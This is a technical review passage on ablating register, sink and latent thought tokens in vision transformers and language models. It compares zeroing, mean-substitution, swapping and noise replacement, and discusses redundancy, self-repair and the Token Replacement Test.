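In DINOv3, a cosine of 0.998 to 0.999 corresponds to a rotation of about 3 degrees. Parodi and colleagues treat this as a genuine disturbance, but it is small. The registers may differ so little between pictures that swapping them is a weak test, or they may differ a good deal in ways that don't affect the patches. In either case, these tasks don't depend on the registers' content, but only the second would show that the network holds substantial information in the registers without needing it.

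Parodi found that a linear probe on the third register of the small DINOv3 predicted the ImageNet class with 50.1% accuracy after the last layer, so this register clearly varies between images. But no later layer uses that vector. The accuracy was 28.9% after the second-to-last layer, and below 14% for every token up to three layers before the end. Exchanging registers therefore removed little class information that other tokens could have used. The exchange is a better test in DINOv2, where the replacements rotated the patch features by about 17 degrees.

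Even the intact models classify at close to chance level until shortly before the last two layers, so zeroing registers can barely lower accuracy in earlier layers. This also complicates the claim by Parodi and colleagues, who report that classification depends on registers only in the last two layers.

Registers from different pictures should be compared after layer normalisation, in the form that attention receives, because comparing them earlier can hide their differences. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) examined the register with the highest norm in the giant DINOv2, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Just before the last layer, its vectors for different pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. A few very large numbers in the vectors dominate this average, so it can be high even if the other numbers differ.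 For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, although their second numbers have opposite signs. If the trained scale in layer normalisation shrinks the first number a hundredfold, the vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a similarity of zero.

All of these results come from frozen features, in tasks that never read the registers directly. Parodi and colleagues leave open whether the registers' content matters for generating pictures or for adapting the model to new tasks. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) studies such a case by giving an image decoder the four registers along with the patches, then substituting other register values while keeping the decoder fixed. Earlier analyses had suggested that registers encode lighting, blur and style, which a classifier can mostly ignore but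 a decoder needs to reproduce a picture. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that registers within one model can differ. Those with the highest norms held little meaningful information, while those with moderate norms held varied information about the image.

### Larger models and untrained registers

Lappe and Giese's conclusion seems to contradict that of Parodi and colleagues. In the last layer of DINOv2, they let the [CLS] token receive information from either the patches or the registers, but not both. They checked whether the same pictures had similar [CLS] vectors with and without the restriction. In the small and base models, the patches alone gave almost the same result as the intact network. In the giant model, the registers alone came closer to the intact network than the patches alone did, and classification from the patches alone was poor.

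The two studies don't conflict on the small and base models, since both suggest that the registers' content contributes little to the [CLS] token. An earlier experiment makes the giant model harder to explain. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, replaced all the registers in DINOv2 with their means after every layer. ImageNet accuracy went from 81.9% to 81.7% in the small model, from 84.8% to 85.0% in the base model and from 86.3% to 86.2% in the large one. In the giant model it stayed at 87.0%. Parodi and colleagues overlook this result when they write that register studies had used zeroing without such controls.

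The two findings about the giant model can both be true, because the experimenters intervened at different times. Lappe and Giese cut off the registers at the last layer, after the network had stored information there, and no later attention layer could retrieve it from other tokens. Sun and colleagues held the registers constant throughout, so information about the whole image had to build up in other tokens. The giant model may normally use the content of its registers but still work without it. Swapping registers between images just before the last layer would test this explanation.

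The untrained register that Jiang and colleagues added to DINOv2 is nearly as useful as trained ones for finding objects. With it, LOST located objects correctly in 53.8% of pictures, compared with 32.2% without it and 56.2% with trained registers. Only the register's starting vector is untrained. The network then fills the register with information about the picture, so the result doesn't show that a register's content is irrelevant.

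In a more relevant experiment in their appendix, they zeroed the neurons that produce high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave every attention head one extra key and value, each an average over 1,000 pictures, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. These vectors were the same for every picture, so the model needed something in that role but not content specific to the picture. This agrees with Parodi and colleagues and with the mean-substitution results from Sun and colleagues.

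### A few huge numbers in language models

Sun and colleagues tested registers because they had found the same pattern in language models. In these models' hidden states, a few numbers, which they call massive activations, are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in the hidden states for a short sentence are massive. They occur in the vectors of the first word and of the first full stop or line break. The largest averages 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical number is about 0.2.

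Setting these few numbers to zero once, after the second layer, raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. Setting the numbers to their means instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing as many ordinary-sized numbers did no harm.

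Normalisation probably explains part of the damage. Suppose a token has the values (300, 3, 4). Dividing by its length gives roughly (1, 0.01, 0.013), so later layers receive almost nothing from the last two numbers. If we set the first number to zero, the same division gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), which makes the other two sixty times larger in the next layer's input.

The massive activations also draw attention to the tokens that carry them, and the values of those tokens then add nearly the same vector to every position. When Sun and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with an explicit constant key and value in each head, it performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations.

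Later work confirmed the result for the mean but not for zeros. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
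| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

In all five models, the register tokens' exact values for a particular text don't matter. Yet the effect of zeroing them ranges from no damage to complete collapse, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict it. So the damage from zeroing can't be used to rank models by how much they depend on the tokens' content.

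A fixed vector can still affect each input differently, because the amount of attention it receives varies. If a head gives 70% of its attention to a token whose value is zero, the other tokens get only 30%, compared with 80% if it gives that token 20%. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes evidence that sinks scale a head's output in this way, depending on the context. Mean-substitution leaves this mechanism in place, so it tests only whether the network needs the token's varying content. A token may still have an important function even if replacing it with its mean does no harm.

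*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that removing the sinks completely made language models worse, while moderately weakening them improved performance.

### The parallel with brain lesions

Lesion studies in neuroscience have a similar problem, because damage to one area can disrupt others connected to it. Parodi and colleagues cite *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed single transistors from a simulated processor that ran three video games. Some removals stopped one game but not the other two. Each of these transistors performs a simple operation unrelated to the game's characters or rules, so calling one the "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake.

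Parodi's earlier post shows how easily zeroing leads to similar conclusions about registers. In it, Parodi calls them "load-bearing", describes some as specialists, and advises users to include them among the features they extract. Parodi had already reported there that mean-substitution preserved classification, and inferred that registers serve as a scaffold for attention. After adding the other controls and tasks, Parodi and colleagues describe the apparent specialisation as exploratory, and note that the models don't seem to need the class information in individual registers for the tasks they tested. They recommend pairing zero-ablation with either mean-substitution, the simplest control, or exchanging registers between images, the strongest test of whether content matters.

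## Testing whether several tokens hold the same information

Zeroing tokens one at a time can miss information that several of them share. To detect this shared information, an experimenter has to zero tokens together and compare the drop in performance with the drops from zeroing each one alone.

### Copies, partners and their interaction

Suppose two latent tokens each hold a single number, and both numbers are 1. If the network outputs the larger number, zeroing either token leaves the output at 1, while zeroing both lowers it to 0. If the network outputs their product, zeroing either token lowers the output to 0, and zeroing both has no further effect.

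Let $D(S)$ be the damage from zeroing a set of tokens $S$. The interaction between two tokens is their joint damage minus the sum of their single damages:

$$I_{ab} = D(\{a,b\}) - D(\{a\}) - D(\{b\})$$

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the larger of the two and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the product. A positive interaction suggests that the tokens can replace each other, and a negative one suggests that each is useless without the other.

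Giving each token a fair share of the total damage doesn't distinguish the larger of the two from the product. The standard method is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages the extra damage from removing a token over every order in which the experimenter could remove the tokens. For the larger of the two, the first removal causes no damage and the second causes a damage of 1, so each token's share is ½. For the product, the first removal causes a damage of 1 and the second causes none, so each share is again ½.

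| Output | Cost of zeroing $a$ alone | Cost of zeroing both | Gain from restoring $a$ after zeroing both | Interaction | Shapley value of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | ½ |
| Average | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Product | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | ½ |

With two tokens, a token's Shapley value is the average of the performance lost when only that token is removed and the performance regained when only that token is restored after both were removed. The interaction is the second quantity minus the first. Averaging discards this difference, so the Shapley value can't distinguish tokens that hold the same information from tokens that work together.

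Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these three cases OR, ADDER and AND gates. They show that removing components from an intact network finds every member of an AND or ADDER gate but can miss members of an OR gate. Restoring components to a damaged network finds the OR gates but can miss members of an AND gate, so they recommend using both methods. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary.

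The interaction also depends on how the experimenter measures damage. Suppose the correct answer leads its rival by 0.7 in log-probability, and each of two tokens contributes 0.4 to that lead. Zeroing one token leaves a lead of 0.3, so the answer stays correct. Zeroing both changes the lead to −0.1, so the answer becomes wrong. The interaction in accuracy is +1, as for perfect copies, even though the two contributions to the lead add. Measuring damage as a distance can instead give a negative interaction when the effects add. Suppose zeroing one token moves the output by (3, 0), zeroing the other moves it by (0, 4), and zeroing both moves it by (3, 4). The changes add exactly, but their lengths are 3, 4 and 5, so the interaction is −2.

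Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, avoid the problem with distances by subtracting the vectors of changes before they measure any length. They also define the interaction for a set $T$ of any size, which in terms of damage is

$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\,D(A)$$

Larger sets matter because a test of pairs misses information held in three places. Suppose the output is the largest of three token values, all equal to 1. Zeroing any one or two of the tokens leaves the output unchanged, so every pair has an interaction of zero. Zeroing all three lowers the output by 1, and the interaction of all three is +1.

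### Four registers that look like copies

Parodi and colleagues zeroed the four registers of the base-size DINOv3 one at a time. Classification accuracy fell by 1.7, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.9 points, which add up to 5.2. Zeroing all four at once lowered accuracy by 36.5 points, seven times that sum. In the base-size DINOv2, zeroing any single register lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points, but zeroing all four together reduced it by 19.3.

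Duplicated information about the picture does not seem to explain the large loss from zeroing all four registers together, although these numbers make the registers look like copies of one another. If it did, replacing all four with means, noise or values from other pictures should have caused a similar loss, but these replacements did practically no harm, as the previous section described.

Two explanations remain. The registers may be redundant in that the network needs at least one normal-looking register, but any of the four will do. Or the zeros may do the damage, if later layers can tolerate the disturbance from one zeroed register but not from four. Losses that simply add up can look like redundancy when only their sum crosses a threshold, as in the accuracy example.

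In the small DINOv2 model, zeroing single registers changed the last layer's attention by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.062 for one register and 0.020 to 0.025 for each of the others. These add up to about 0.13, close to the 0.144 for zeroing all four together. In the small DINOv3 model, the single divergences add up to about 0.12, compared with 0.177 for zeroing all the registers together. The disturbance grows roughly in step with the number of zeros, or somewhat faster, with no sign of a sudden jump at the last register. This slightly favours an accumulating distribution shift, but divergences need not add, and the single-register accuracy figures come from the larger models. Parodi and colleagues caution that zeroing even one register shifts the distribution, so they read these results as sensitivity to that shift and not as dependence on content.

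Four registers have 16 subsets, and the published results cover the intact model, the four single removals and the removal of all four. Testing the remaining six pairs and four triples would do much to distinguish two explanations. If one normal register is enough, damage should stay small until all four are removed. If the disturbance accumulates, removing two or three registers should cause more damage than removing one and less than removing all four.

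A jump at the last register could still be a threshold effect, so the experimenter should also separate the effect of the zeros from the effect of losing the registers. One test keeps the four registers intact and adds four extra tokens, held at zero after every layer. If performance collapses, the zeros do harm even when no register is missing. If performance holds up, the result is less conclusive, because the intact registers still draw attention away from the zeros. The opposite test masks all four registers in every layer, which removes them without introducing zeros. If masking hurts performance as much as zeroing does, the network probably needs something to attend to in those positions.

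### Copies and codes spread over many units

Even with real redundancy, a small effect from each single removal doesn't imply that the removed parts are copies of one another. Suppose 100 units each supply one hundredth of a layer's output. They could all respond to the same feature of the input, or each could respond to a different one. Zeroing a single unit removes 1% of the output either way. The two cases differ in the rank of the units' joint contribution, which is how many numbers are needed to describe it for each input. The rank is 1 if all the units respond together, and 100 if each responds to its own feature and writes in its own direction.

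*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) found both arrangements in a single 12-layer language model with 125 million parameters. The model's feed-forward layers are built from units that are easier to interpret than usual. Many of these units multiply the outputs of two feature detectors, each between 0 and 1, so they are active only when both features are present. Zeroing any one such unit had almost no effect on the loss, but zeroing all of them in every layer raised it by 0.65, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by almost half.

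To find out why removing single units did nothing, Oskin recorded what these units jointly add to the residual stream in one layer, zeroed the units, and then added back a limited-rank approximation of their contribution. In the first layer, a rank-4 approximation restored 95% of the lost performance. That layer computes only a handful of distinct things, with about 180 units for each, and each of these things has a single unit whose activity correlates with it above 0.9. In the tenth and eleventh layers, restoring the lost performance took a rank of about 256, and the best single unit correlated at only 0.4 to 0.7 with what the group computed.

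The approximation has to be judged by its effect on the loss, not by how much of the units' activity it captures. In every layer, one pattern accounted for 74% to 90% of the variance, but in the eleventh layer, adding back that pattern alone restored only 3.7% of the loss. An experimenter who used the size of units' activity to identify the important ones would have picked the wrong units.

Oskin trained each model only once and studied parts of feed-forward layers rather than tokens, but the method should carry over. For a group of latent tokens, the experimenter could join their vectors into one long vector, replace it with its mean, and add back approximations of increasing rank. If one token needs rank 10 on its own and a group of four also needs 10, the tokens probably hold the same information. If the group needs 40, they hold different information. This works only if one copy is a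 linear function of another, and a network could store the same fact in two tokens without such a relation.

### When later layers compensate

Removing tokens may also have little effect because the rest of the network compensates for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair and first studied it in the attention heads and layers of language models.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John described earlier. Three heads are mainly responsible for writing the correct name into the output. Gong and colleagues found that the correct name scores 2.57 higher than the other name in the intact model, and that removing the three heads changes this difference by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head alone.

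In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found compensation between whole layers and used a small model to show that an unchanged output has two opposite explanations. A component passes on its input, $x = u$, and a later component adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. If the later component always cancels the earlier one, $f = -x$, the output is 0 both before and after $x$ is set to zero. If the later component adds nothing while $x$ is intact but supplies $u$ when $x$ is missing, the output is $u$ both before and after. The information reaches the output only in the second case, which is easy to identify by varying $u$ and checking whether the intact output changes with it.

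Rushing and Nanda extended the work to several model families in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They traced part of the effect to layer normalisation, which scales up the remaining activations when a component is removed. They also found neurons in late layers that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

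Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one after all. In their account, most apparent backups are counterweights that already push against the removed signal in the intact model, so removing the signal only releases them. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons gradually. With $\lambda = 1$ for the intact signal, −1 for the signal of the opposite answer and 0 for the midpoint, a later unit's contribution to the correct verdict follows a straight line:

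$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose a unit's own contribution is 3 and $\gamma = -3$. The unit contributes 0 in the intact model and 3 at the midpoint, so it looks like a backup that switched on, although it follows the same rule throughout. Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal levels also predicted the contributions at levels in between. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John sentences followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Because the other three did not, and the straight line holds only between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the claim of a single mechanism goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

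If a neuron has the value 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, the midpoint is 4 and zero lies at $\lambda = -2$ on the same scale. Zeroing the neuron therefore removes the signal for "true" and supplies a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement does.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in one experiment on the model Pythia-410M. The experimenters removed ten heads that retrieve words from earlier text, one after another. The backup response grew as they removed more heads. Meanwhile, other heads that normally lower the score of the predicted word did so less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal.

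Some of this opposition occurs in ordinary processing, without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this mechanism can't explain its backup heads. Residual connections also help models tolerate a missing layer, because later layers still receive everything from before it. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) found that models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy when single layers were deleted or neighbouring ones swapped, although removing the first layer was catastrophic.

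### How far self-repair applies to tokens

Removing a head or layer leaves the contents of the other positions in place, so a backup component can still read the same source. Zeroing a latent token removes the source itself. If only one of FlatDINO's 32 tokens holds a fact about a picture, no later head can recover it, because the decoder has no other access to the picture and can at best guess from the remaining tokens. A model with such a bottleneck can therefore repair picture-specific content only if other tokens hold the same or closely related information. This doesn't apply to registers, because the patches remain available throughout. Normalisation and counterweights can compensate in either case.

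The closest evidence about positions comes from *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026). Garg and Beck trained small transformers on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 and corrupted between 10% and 90% of the input positions, in some runs by zeroing them. The models often still predicted the right next number, although they had never seen corrupted sequences in training. To see where the recovery took place, Garg and Beck restored the correct internal values at chosen positions. At the first of ten layers, this had about 20 times as much effect at corrupted positions as at clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, the effect was larger at clean positions, and near the final layer almost all of it was at the position that makes the prediction. Five pretrained language models showed a similar shift.

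The network therefore compensated for the damage mostly by using the surviving positions rather than repairing the corrupted ones. Latent tokens would likely allow the same compensation if their information overlaps. But a regular number sequence is so redundant that two or three terms determine the rest, while an image tokenizer is trained to pack a picture into few tokens. Garg and Beck treat corrupted inputs as a separate problem from ablation inside a network.

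### Designs and what they cost

Testing every combination of 32 tokens would take about 4.3 billion settings, so every practical design leaves something out.

| Design | Settings for 32 tokens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one token | 32 | Any information that another token also holds |
| Keep one token, remove the rest | 32 | Tokens that work only together |
| Remove each pair | 496 | Information held in three or more tokens |
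| Remove each triple | 4,960 | Information held in four or more |
| Remove a chosen group, then each other token as well | At most 32 | Copies that don't involve the group |
| Remove tokens one after another in a fixed order | 32 | How the costs depend on the order |

Testing all 496 pairs of tokens on 10,000 photographs would take almost five million decoder runs. Testing them on 500 photographs takes 248,000 runs, fewer than the single-token experiment on FlatDINO. This smaller sample is enough to find large interactions, which the experimenter can then measure on more photographs.

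It also helps to start with likely candidates, such as the five global tokens that Calvo-González and Fleuret found in one version of FlatDINO. Tokens that affect the same patches have more opportunity to duplicate one another than tokens that affect opposite corners. Five tokens have only 32 subsets, and the existing single-token experiment already covers six of them. Ablating the other 26 would show whether the five tokens hold the same information about the scene or each hold a different part of it.

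If the experimenter already knows one important group, the conditional design is the most efficient. Gong and colleagues score each remaining component by how much its effect grows when the group is removed. They prove that measuring single components in the intact model can't always identify backups, because a completely inactive backup can have the same activity and the same zero effect as a component that does nothing. On the Mary and John sentences, their score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method using only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads, which did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The score therefore identifies backups for the particular group, not just heads that matter in a damaged network.

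Removing tokens one after another takes little compute, but the result depends on the order. Suppose the output is $\max(a, b) + c$ and all three tokens equal 1. Removing $a$, $b$ and $c$ in turn lowers the output by 0, 1 and 1. If $b$ is removed before $a$, the first drop of 1 comes from removing $a$ instead. The experimenter should repeat the sequence in several random orders and report how each token's effect varies with its position. Reporting only the average effect would estimate each token's Shapley value but hide this variation.

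Keep-only tests are the restoration runs described at the start of this section. If keeping one token preserves most of the output, the other tokens may help but aren't needed to preserve most of it. The result depends heavily on the values that replace those other tokens, as it did in the circuit experiments described earlier. Means are usually safer than zeros. If the values come from another picture, taking all 31 from the same one at least keeps them consistent with each other. Tokenizers trained with nested dropout are easier to test because their decoders have learned to work with only the first few tokens.

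Sampling random subsets is a compromise. In each run, the experimenter removes a random selection of tokens and records the damage. Let $r_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is missing and 0 otherwise. A regression then estimates the single effects and the interactions together:

$$D \approx \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i r_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}\,r_i r_j$$

For 32 tokens this has 529 coefficients, so estimating them takes more than 529 different subsets unless most interactions are close to zero. If half the tokens are missing in every run, the estimates describe a badly damaged network. Removing four at a time keeps the network closer to normal operation and still tests six pairs per run.

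### Removing whole groups of visual tokens

Sometimes the tokens themselves suggest the groups. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, studied LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that passes image patches to a language model as tokens. These aren't latent tokens, since each starts from a patch, but the design would work just as well for latent tokens. Fan and colleagues grouped tokens by the similarity of their vectors and found three kinds:

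- Sink tokens are nearly the same for every picture, and some of them attract a lot of attention in the language model.
- Dead tokens, about 30% of the total, also barely differ between pictures but receive little attention.
- Alive tokens, about 60%, differ between pictures and have vectors closer to those of words.

They then deleted one group at a time from the language model's input and measured performance on four kinds of task:

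| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Avoiding false claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many alive tokens | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Deleting single dead tokens would have shown very little, because hundreds of similar tokens might have supplied the same information. Deleting the whole group rules that out. The last row is a good control because removing the same number of alive tokens clearly lowered performance, especially at locating objects. Still, removing about half of the alive tokens lowered the average by only 2.6 points, so they are also fairly redundant for these tasks.

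The result for sinks could mean that they are replaceable rather than useless. After the deletion, the attention that had gone to visual sinks moved to similar tokens in the text of the prompt, so the model may need some sink but not these particular ones. Deleting the visual sinks while masking the textual ones would test this. Fan and colleagues report removing sinks and dead tokens separately, which doesn't show that a model can lose both groups at once.

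According to the supplement to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, the larger LLaVA-1.5 has nearly the same clusters, but Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL don't have the repetitive ones. Fan and colleagues' conference abstract nonetheless describes the three groups as consistent across models. The dead tokens probably come from the CLIP image encoder that the two LLaVA models share, so anyone who wants to remove them from another model should first check that it has them.

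## Reading a result of no change in visual thought tokens

Researchers have replaced the thought tokens of several vision-language models with noise, copies of one vector or tokens from other pictures, and accuracy often barely changed. This usually means the models can answer without the tokens' content. It doesn't show whether the models ignore that content when it is present, or whether the tokens helped during training.

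### How models learn to produce visual thoughts

A visual thought should represent a picture that would help with the answer, such as a close-up of the relevant object or a depth map. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, describe a recipe that four recent models share. Each training question comes with an intermediate picture, which an image encoder turns into a few target vectors called oracle tokens. The model learns to emit a start marker, produce a short block of thought tokens, emit an end marker and continue in words. The training loss has two parts:

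$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, z, x) \;+\; \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(\hat{z}_k, z_k^*)$$

The first part is low when the model gives the right words $y$ a high probability, given the question and image $x$ and the thought tokens $z$. The second is low when the vectors the model produces, $\hat{z}_k$, are close to the oracle tokens $z_k^*$. The constant $\gamma$ sets their relative weight.

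Neither part forces the answer to depend on the thought tokens, because the model may get everything it needs from $x$.

Higher accuracy after training with visual thought tokens is weak evidence that the model uses them, because the training data alone can raise accuracy. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned on the same data. On V\*, a test of small details in high-resolution pictures, the original model scored 76.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning without thought tokens raised this to 81.7%, while versions with thought tokens scored between 79.6% and 82.2%. Across four benchmarks, the versions with thought tokens scored on average 0.7 to 2 points higher than the ordinary fine-tuned model.

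Even that small gain need not come from the tokens' content. The extra positions give the model more computation before it answers, and the markers may act as a cue. The second part of the loss may also improve the model's weights in ways that help even when the tokens are absent.

### The Token Replacement Test

Zhang and colleagues designed the Token Replacement Test to separate the effect of the thought tokens' content from these other effects. They overwrite only the thought-token vectors, just before the model takes them as input, and keep the image, question, number of tokens and decoding procedure fixed.

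| Replacement | If accuracy holds | If accuracy changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own tokens, written back | The replacement code probably works | The code itself alters the result |
| Zeros | The model doesn't need the content | It lost content, or zeros disrupted it |
| Plain noise | The model doesn't need the content | It lost content, or the noise had the wrong scale |
| Matched noise | The model doesn't need the content | It lost content, or the noise was still unlike real tokens |
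| First token repeated | The tokens need not differ | Their differences matter, or a run of copies disrupted the model |
| Oracle tokens | Better content wouldn't help | The model can use good content |

To check the software, the experimenter can intercept the model's own tokens and reinsert them unchanged. Every answer should then be the same as in an ordinary run. Comparing individual answers is useful because a faulty replacement could leave the average unchanged by chance.

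Mirage, one of the systems Zhang and colleagues tested, produces more tokens for some questions than for others, so replacing the tokens' content might also change their number. The researchers therefore count the tokens in the intact run for each question and force the same number in the altered run.

### Continuous and discrete depth tokens

For a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues trained two models, LLaVA-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to produce an encoded depth map before answering. Each test picture has three, four or five marked points, and the model must say which is closest to the camera. There are 124 pictures of each kind, 372 in total. In the continuous version, the depth tokens are vectors from an image encoder. In the discrete version, they are 100 entries from a codebook. Accuracy in per cent was:

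| Depth tokens | LLaVA, continuous | Qwen, continuous | LLaVA, discrete | Qwen, discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 74.5 | 68.5 | 77.7 | 71.2 |
| Oracle | 74.7 | 67.7 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| Random | 72.6 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 51.3 |
| First repeated | 74.5 | 68.0 | – | – |
| Constant | – | – | 73.7 | 58.9 |

Replacing continuous tokens with random ones lowers the score by 1 to 2 points, or seven questions for LLaVA and five for Qwen. With oracle injection, LLaVA answers one more question correctly and Qwen answers three fewer. Differences this small are within the variation between runs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the Qwen test for another purpose, Qwen scored 68.0% with random tokens, compared with 67.2% in the first test, and a change in how the software stored intermediate results raised the intact model's score by 1.1 points.

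The table for continuous depth tokens in *Ablate-to-Validate* has no row for zeros or for matched noise. The introduction does report that zeros cause little or no loss, and an appendix lists zeros among the replacements for these models. Still, the results for continuous depth tokens can't show whether zeroing gives a different answer from the other tests, because the table lacks those rows.

The discrete tokens clearly affect accuracy, especially in Qwen. The constant replacement fills all 100 positions with codebook entry 0, which the model was trained on, so it is a less unusual input than a vector of zeros. It lowers Qwen's accuracy to 58.9%, the same score as when the model is trained without depth tokens. Random entries lower it by another 7.5 points, probably because they describe a false depth map instead of none. Oracle injection adds 9.4 points, so Qwen can use a better depth map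 than the one it produces.

This doesn't show that discrete tokens are inherently more useful. The Qwen comparison uses 4 continuous tokens and 100 discrete ones, and the LLaVA comparison uses 64 and 100. The appendix also lists a weight of zero for the depth part of the loss in the reported continuous LLaVA runs. If that isn't an error, this model wasn't directly trained to predict depth, so the weak effect of its tokens is less surprising.

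### What the zero row alone would suggest

Zhang and colleagues then applied the test to three existing systems. Mirage reuses hidden states as visual thoughts in the middle of its text, and they tested it on 400 problems of planning a route past obstacles. Mull-Tokens adds latent tokens that may hold visual or verbal information. CoVT trains its thought tokens to reproduce information from specialised vision models, for instance models of depth. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, on the BLINK visual tests for Mull-Tokens and on the two- and three-dimensional parts of CV-Bench for CoVT:

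| Thought tokens | Mirage | Mull-Tokens | CoVT, 2D | CoVT, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 76.25 | 63.7 | 76.3 | 80.8 |
| Zeros | 51.5 | 63.4 | 59.0 | 69.0 |
| Plain noise | 74.75 | 63.9 | 21.4 | 19.0 |
| Matched noise | 76.25 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 79.2 |
| First repeated | 75.75 | 63.7 | 76.3 | 80.8 |

Zeroing the visual thoughts lowers Mirage's score by about 25 points, CoVT's by 12 to 17 and Mull-Tokens' by almost nothing. Matched noise removes the same content but doesn't lower Mirage's score, and it lowers CoVT's by less than 2 points and Mull-Tokens' by 0.4. Nearly all the damage in the zero row therefore comes from the zeros themselves, and that row alone would overstate how much Mirage and CoVT rely on the content of their visual thoughts. Plain noise does far more harm than zeros in CoVT, so noise is not always the milder ablation.

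The intact Mirage scored 26.1% on the depth pictures, the same as guessing among three, four or five points, which would give (33.3 + 25 + 20)/3 = 26.1%. It therefore had no useful depth information to lose when zeros replaced its tokens. Its accuracy still fell to 8.1%, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that depth questions are especially sensitive to the tokens. However, the scoring counts unreadable answers as wrong, and a score so far below chance suggests that the zeros stopped Mirage from giving readable answers.

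The results for Mull-Tokens and CoVT may also show less than they seem to. According to the appendix, the Mull-Tokens prompt contains 20 copies of one placeholder token, whose input vector is the same for every picture. Copying the first over the others changes nothing, which would explain why the scores are identical. These input vectors also contain no picture-specific content for matched noise to remove. Information about the picture reaches these positions through attention in later layers, which the replacement doesn't prevent.

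The appendix says the CoVT replacements act on placeholder embeddings too, but the main text says they act on the vectors the model predicted. If the appendix is right, the test shows that these systems tolerate different starting vectors, but not that the answer is independent of what the positions hold later. Mirage doesn't have this problem, because its overwritten vectors are the model's own output for the question.

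### Other image regions and skipped thoughts

Viveiros and colleagues tested LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn, which differ mainly in how they build the oracle tokens and whether the model receives those or its own tokens during early training. For one replacement, they encoded a region cropped from an unrelated picture in the same way as the oracle tokens. The resulting tokens resemble those used in training but are irrelevant to the question. They also skipped the thoughts by placing the end marker immediately after the start marker, which removes the extra positions along with their content.

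These are the accuracies in per cent on VisCoT, a collection of questions about picture details that also supplied much of the training data for LVR, LanteRn and Monet:

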